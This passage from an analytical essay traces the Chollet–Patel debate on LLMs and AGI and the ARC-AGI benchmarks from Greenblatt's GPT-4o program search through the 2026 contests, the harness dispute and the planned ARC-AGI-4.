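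Patel made the stronger argument in this exchange. If a system can do most of a job, its economic effects don't depend on whether we call it intelligent. The record of OpenAI's research agents in 2026 also fits poorly with the idea that such a system would be found out on the first day, though the agents still failed at most of the longer tasks. Chollet's employment forecast runs until 2029 and may yet come true, but that would be weak evidence about what LLMs can do, because cheaper software could increase the demand for engineers.

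Chollet's harshest charge was that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by "probably like 5-10 years". He said it had led other companies to stop publishing their best research, and that the excitement over LLMs had drawn people and money away from everything else. Knoop added that open publication had produced the transformer, the network design behind LLMs, while the GPT-4 and Gemini papers left out the technical details. Patel did not contest the charge, but his friends held that scaling builds up knowledge that any later reasoning system can use, which is one answer to it. Chollet accepted much of this, saying that intelligence without an extensive memory would not be very useful, and his own hybrid needs a strong network to guide the search. The number of years lost is guesswork, and it is hard to see LLMs as purely a detour from AGI if they would also be part of it.

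### Greenblatt's test

Within days, AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt tested the argument with GPT-4o, as described in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (2024). For each puzzle, GPT-4o received the grids as images and text, along with several handwritten examples of careful reasoning, and wrote about 5,000 Python programs that might implement the rule. Greenblatt's software ran them on the puzzle's examples and picked the 12 most promising programs that failed. GPT-4o then received the output of those programs and wrote about 3,000 corrected versions. The final answer came from a vote among the programs that got every example right.

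Before the corrections, the method solved 37% of a sample of public evaluation tasks. With them, it solved about a fifth of the remaining tasks, bringing the total to 50%. The ARC Prize team checked a smaller version of the system, which it said used 2,048 programs per task, and that version scored slightly lower.

| Tasks | Greenblatt's method | GPT-4o answering directly |
|---|---|---|
| Training tasks set aside for testing (easier) | 72% | not reported |
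| Public evaluation, sample of 100 | 50% | not reported |
| Public evaluation, ARC Prize's figures | 42% | 9% |
| Semi-private evaluation | 43% | 5% |

Greenblatt first presented the 50% as a record, comparing it with the earlier 34%. He accepted a correction when readers pointed out that the 34% came from the private tasks and that the same older system had scored over 50% on the public ones. The semi-private result is more informative, because GPT-4o's training data probably included the public tasks, which were on the internet. GPT-4o did no worse on the semi-private tasks, so memorized answers are unlikely to explain its success.

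Chollet replied that generating many programs, running them and keeping the ones that work is program synthesis, with the LLM pointing the search to the right area. He had already described such a system in a 2020 talk, and when Patel mentioned an early version of the experiment in the interview, he called the use of a code interpreter "legitimate". Greenblatt's success therefore supports the remedy Chollet had been recommending since 2017.

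Greenblatt's result fits less well with Chollet's claim that LLMs are "not really synthesizing new programs on the fly". Greenblatt argued that searching a few thousand programs can work only if the model's suggestions are already close to the right one. A rough calculation supports him. Picking one program out of 8,000 supplies at most 13 bits of information (2^13 is 8,192), but even a short Python program usually takes well over a hundred bits to specify. GPT-4o had to supply most of the rest. Some of that was ordinary Python, which Chollet could fairly attribute to memory, and Greenblatt's six days of work on the prompts also contributed. But the model still had to connect those familiar pieces to a puzzle it had probably never seen.

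The experiment also raises doubts about what the 5% score measured. Greenblatt found that GPT-4o could not reliably read the colours in an image of a grid larger than 12 by 12 cells, and that it often made small coding mistakes. The unfamiliarity of the puzzles therefore does not explain all of its failures. On the other hand, the search was very inefficient compared with a person, who needs to consider only a handful of possible rules. Each doubling of the number of programs added only about three percentage points, and Greenblatt estimated that reaching 70% would take some two million programs per puzzle.

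Chollet's reply thus confirms his proposal for a hybrid but narrows his criticism of LLMs to models that must answer directly, without search or adaptation. That narrower criticism has held up well. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that such models still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. But it is not an objection to scaling a model and then adding search, which is roughly what Patel's friends had proposed. Greenblatt complained that if a Python interpreter is enough to make a system a hybrid, saying that hybrids are necessary means little, since human programmers need interpreters too. One reader answered that the claim still ruled out an LLM getting a high score by writing the output grids itself, with no interpreter to check its work.

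## Reasoning models and his revised forecast, September 2024 to December 2026

In June 2024 Chollet agreed with Patel that if an LLM scored 80% on ARC-AGI-1 within a year, AI would quite possibly be on track for AGI. OpenAI passed 80% six months later, with a model that reasons at length before it answers.

### From o1 to o3

OpenAI released the first of these reasoning models, o1-preview, in September 2024. It writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding chains that led to good answers, which is roughly what Patel's friends had expected. It scored 18% on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1, compared with 5% for GPT-4o and 14% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

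Chollet interpreted o1 as searching over possible chains of thought, much like a search over possible programs. In his vector-program account, this meant the model could combine stored programs into a new sequence instead of retrieving one. He was guessing, because OpenAI kept o1's workings secret. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, which reasons in a single chain without a separate search procedure, and it scored about 15%, close to o1-preview. A model can evidently learn to try a step, detect a mistake and go back within a single chain, so if that counts as search, training an LLM can produce it.

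The 2024 ARC Prize contest gave Chollet better support. The winning team, the ARChitects, solved 53.5% of the private tasks. Jack Cole's team reached 55.5% but did not publish its code, so it could not win. Both teams used Cole's earlier method of retraining the model on each puzzle. In a typical version, software makes more examples by rotating, mirroring and recolouring the demonstration grids. It hides some outputs so that the model can practise predicting them, then resets the model before the next puzzle.

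On 20 December 2024, ARC Prize announced that OpenAI's o3 had scored much higher, solving 75.7% of the semi-private tasks with six attempts at each, for about $20 a task. With 1,024 attempts and 172 times as much computing power, it solved 87.5%. At the same rate, that would cost about $3,400 a task, and ARC Prize later raised its cost estimates about tenfold. Chollet estimated that paying a person to solve a task would cost around $5.

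Chollet called o3 a surprising and important step change, and accepted that it could adapt to new tasks in a way that earlier GPT models could not. He later described this ability as a degree of fluid intelligence. But he did not think o3 was AGI, because it still failed some very easy puzzles. He expected it to score below 30% on ARC-AGI-2, which was then in preparation. He said AGI would be here when nobody could devise tasks that were easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

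In the interview with Patel, Chollet had made an exception for models whose developers trained them to anticipate the test. OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on about three quarters of the public training tasks. This was within the rules, because those tasks exist for training and the score came from hidden tasks. But it is unclear how much of the result came from practice with the format, because ARC Prize had no version without this training to compare.

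The o3 that OpenAI released to the public in April 2025 was a smaller model, and according to ARC Prize, OpenAI had not trained it on any ARC data. It scored 53% at its medium setting, about ten times GPT-4o's result, so most of the advance over older models did not depend on training on ARC's tasks. Chollet had been wrong about the timing. He can claim to have been half right about the method, since models improved by doing more work on each new problem, but they were still LLMs.

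### Ndea and ARC-AGI-2

By then Chollet had left Google and, as MEXC recounts, had founded a company with Knoop to develop AGI through program synthesis. They announced the company, Ndea, in January 2025. It plans to combine neural networks with program search, an approach Chollet had recommended since 2017. Ndea is a bet that reasoning models are an expensive and roundabout way of doing the same thing.

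ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the coloured grids but left out puzzles that brute-force search could solve. Many new puzzles combine several rules, make a rule depend on its context, or give a shape a meaning that holds only within that puzzle. The human study in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) found that people with no prior training could solve every task. The public version of o3 scored 3%. Chollet had predicted under 30% for a larger version, but the drop was even steeper than he expected. The new puzzles were not nearly that much harder for people, so o3's way of solving the old ones was less general than its 87.5% score had suggested.

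That year's contest drew 1,455 teams, and the winner scored 24% at $0.20 a task. Commercial models scored higher when developers spent more and ran them in a loop. Poetiq, for example, had a model write a program for each puzzle, run it, check the result and correct the errors, and then combined several independent runs. The Decoder reported in *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* that Poetiq had effectively solved ARC-AGI-1. By December 2025 Poetiq had also reached 54% on ARC-AGI-2.

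According to the article, ARC had suffered the fate of earlier benchmarks, with newer methods "simply overpowering it". The Foundation found some evidence for a related worry, that models had been trained on ARC puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025 refinement loops drive AI reasoning progress* (2025), a summary of its analysis, reports that models used the correct ARC colours in their reasoning without being told what they were. The models receive grids as digits, so if a model calls a 2 "red" without a key, its training data probably included ARC puzzles. This weakens ARC as a test of the developer-aware generalization that Chollet wanted to measure, since the developers had prepared the system for this kind of task. It does not mean the model had memorized the hidden answers.

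The Foundation responded by designing a new format. It also concluded more broadly that automating a task requires a model with enough knowledge of the field and a feedback signal that can verify its answers. In its view, AI reasoning is still tied to what the model already knows, whereas a person can reason about something wholly unfamiliar. Knoop, writing for ARC Prize (2025), ranked reasoning systems alongside the invention of LLMs but wrote that "we still need new ideas to achieve AGI".

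One later experiment supports Chollet's preference for hybrids. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger built a solver that has no neural network and looks for the shortest program that reproduces a puzzle's examples. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks for a tiny fraction of a cent each. Combined with the neural system that had won the 2025 contest, it reached 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, better than either alone. The gain was modest, and far larger ones soon came from elsewhere.

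Chollet explained his updated view in a 2025 talk for Y Combinator, a start-up investor. He said that the field had moved in 2024 from scaling up pretraining to test-time adaptation, and that this change had finally produced progress on ARC. He also proposed what he calls the kaleidoscope hypothesis, that the world looks endlessly novel but consists of a fairly small number of patterns in new combinations. An intelligent system would extract those patterns from experience and recombine them to handle new situations. That year he cut his estimate of the time to AGI from about ten years to five. According to the MEXC profile, he also expects AGI around 2030 and doubts that anyone could stop it.

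### ARC-AGI-3 and the dispute over memory

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the static puzzles with games. At each step, the player receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 possible colours and a list of permitted actions (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). The player gets no instructions or stated goal, and must find out what the objects are, what each action does and what counts as winning.

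The score depends on how many actions the player takes on each level, compared with people playing for the first time. A score of 100% requires finishing every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline. At launch, ARC Prize divided the baseline number of actions by the AI's number and squared the result. If the baseline for a level was 20 actions, an AI that took 40 earned 25%, and one that took 200 earned 1%. An AI could therefore solve many levels and still get a very low score.

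This benchmark comes closer to Chollet's 2019 definition than any of his others. Each action yields a little information, so the number of actions roughly measures experience, which the earlier benchmarks held constant.

In March the best verified score for a frontier model was 0.51%. Two months later the Foundation studied 160 games played by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which both still scored below 1%, as reported in The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. The low scores reflected misunderstandings of the games as well as wasted moves. The most common problem, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, was that a model noticed a local effect but built the wrong theory of the game around it. For instance, it might see that an action rotated an object without working out why that mattered.

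The scores also reflected the harness, the software that feeds a model its observations and decides what it can remember between steps. ARC Prize's standard harness keeps only the notes the model chooses to write and discards the rest of its reasoning after each step. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) objected to this in July. OpenAI had been puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly at simple games when it had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics. It turned on two features that its customers can already use: retaining the model's reasoning from step to step, and compaction, which condenses a long history so that the model can keep working from it. The score tripled, and Sol finished all six levels of one game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

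ARC Prize then added a second setup, the provider adapter, which keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction. On 3 September it published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which reports that OpenAI's next model scored 62.7% on the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter.

| Model, 2026 | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Best frontier model, March | 0.51% | not reported |
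| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | 7.8% | not reported |
| Claude Opus 5, by August | 30.2% | not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, by December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, by December | 81.2% | not reported |

Constantin (2026) concluded that Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model. Other harnesses had already produced similar jumps. NVIDIA (2026) raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100% with its own agent system. Zeng and colleagues reached about 99% on the public games by having models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened in the game, and use it to plan. The 99% is somewhat inflated, because they used a stronger model to rerun the games with low scores and kept the better result. Their method is still the kind of program synthesis Chollet recommends, with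 an LLM writing the programs.

Constantin's title goes too far in Astra's case. The adapter lets the model remember its own thinking, as every human player does, but contains nothing about the games and suggests no strategy. The 99.9% is therefore a fairer comparison with people. ARC Prize publishes the adapter results separately and, also reasonably, regards the standard harness as the fair comparison between companies because it treats every model alike. Fable 5.2 beat GPT-6.2 Astra by eleven points under the same restriction, so the standard score measures something about a model, perhaps including how well it takes notes.

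Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. The standard test cost less with more reasoning, falling from $48,090 at the medium setting to $26,098 at the maximum, because the model needed fewer moves. By the criterion Chollet had chosen, a machine was now learning unfamiliar games at least as efficiently as people.

His formula also counts priors, and nobody outside OpenAI knows what prior knowledge Astra had when it played the games. ARC Prize (2026) argues that players cannot memorize the games because the test set is hidden, but as with the earlier benchmarks, a company could still train a model on similar ones. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the Foundation's claim the previous year that AI reasoning is limited to the model's knowledge, unless "knowledge" includes general skill at working out rules.

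Chollet changed his forecast again, bringing his AGI date forward and saying that progress had been "twice as fast" as he had predicted, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026). The article does not give the revised year.

### Marcus and the symbolic world models

At Astra's launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "Welcome to the AGI era". In *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, Bauschard (2026) interprets this as a claim about history, not a measurement. *Is GPT-6 Astra AGI?* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that ARC Prize would not call Astra AGI. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who began criticizing deep learning before Chollet began criticizing LLMs, also disputed Brockman's claim.

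Both skeptics were interested in how Astra kept track of a game. It wrote the rules as logical statements and invented a compact shorthand for the state of play, which recorded details such as the current level, the direction a hub was facing and the lengths of mechanisms. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, found this "*extraordinarily* vindicating" after nearly a decade of arguing that AI needs symbolic models of the world. He added that nobody yet knew how robust the ability was, and he expected plenty of trouble with open-ended real-world tasks.

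Chollet could claim the same vindication, since he too had said that reasoning needs discrete, program-like structures. Astra is good evidence that explicit symbols help a system reason about something new, but it doesn't show that engineers must build a symbolic component alongside the neural network. As far as anyone outside OpenAI can tell, the network learned to write the symbols itself. Marcus rightly complains that OpenAI has said little about how Astra works, so it could have other components. Until OpenAI confirms that it does, neither he nor Chollet can count Astra as the kind of hybrid he had in mind.

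The two men differ more in how they respond to such results. Chollet has twice shortened his forecast. Marcus considers success on ARC impressive but beside the point, and looks instead to ten difficult tasks he made a bet about in 2024. As far as he knew, no AI had managed any of them.

### The 2026 contest and the question of invention

On 4 December 2026 the Foundation announced the results of the year's contests. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, scored 91.25% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks, up from 24% for the previous winner. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that four teams passed 85% and every winning system is open source and can run offline. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) describes Chen's award as the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize. The rules in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* (2026) had guaranteed that prize to the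 top scorer because this was the benchmark's last year in the contest. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, and the $700,000 grand prize there went unclaimed.

These results support Chollet's view that method matters more than size, since the contest's hardware limits still applied. One model, trained from scratch with only 76 million parameters, less than a third as many as Cole's 2024 model, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. A high score alone does not show how far the entrants relied on large numbers of practice puzzles.

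The Foundation is now developing ARC-AGI-4 for release in early 2027. It is meant to test what the organizers call the invention gap, the difference between applying known ideas and creating new ones. Critics can fairly ask whether any result would satisfy a group that replaces its test each time AI beats it. The Foundation answers that the series measures the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI, so the test has to change as the gap closes. In Chollet's favor, he had said before o3's success that ARC-AGI-1 was flawed, and he correctly predicted that o3 would struggle with ARC-AGI-2.

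Chollet's own sign of AGI concerned tasks that are easy for ordinary people. Invention fits it less well, because creating a genuinely new idea is not easy. ARC-AGI-4 could stay within his criterion by testing small, everyday inventions, such as finding a new use for a tool. If it requires more than that, a failure would no longer show that AI lacks an ability most people have.

AI had also produced new mathematics by the time of the announcement. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Faisal reports that the ARC Prize team cited this proof and OpenAI's work on the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluids under an outside force, as evidence that AI can exhaustively work through open problems once someone has formalized them. In the team's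 view, AI does this with the same abilities that ARC-AGI-3 tests: setting goals, planning, remembering and exploring.

"Exhaustively" cannot be literally true. A proof checker rejects wrong steps but gives little guidance about which steps to try. If a proof took 100 steps and each offered only ten plausible moves, there would be 10^100 sequences, far more than any computer could check. Chollet made the same point about program search in 2017. Something guided Claude and Alpöge through those possibilities, on a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for more than 160 years. It would be strange to say they succeeded by applying known ideas if no one had known how to apply them.

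A better reason for caution is that Alpöge says he guided the approach until Claude outpaced him near the end, so some of the important ideas may have been his. Another is that the question was old and precisely stated, and a computer could confirm the answer. No such check exists for inventing a new concept or seeing that a question is worth asking. Even on well-defined problems, AI's record is uneven. Pixel Magazine reports that Astra solved two of the 68 open problems in a new mathematics benchmark, at up to $300 an attempt. The proofs are therefore consistent with Chollet's claim that AI lacks some kinds of invention, but those kinds no longer include finding a proof that generations of experts had failed to find.
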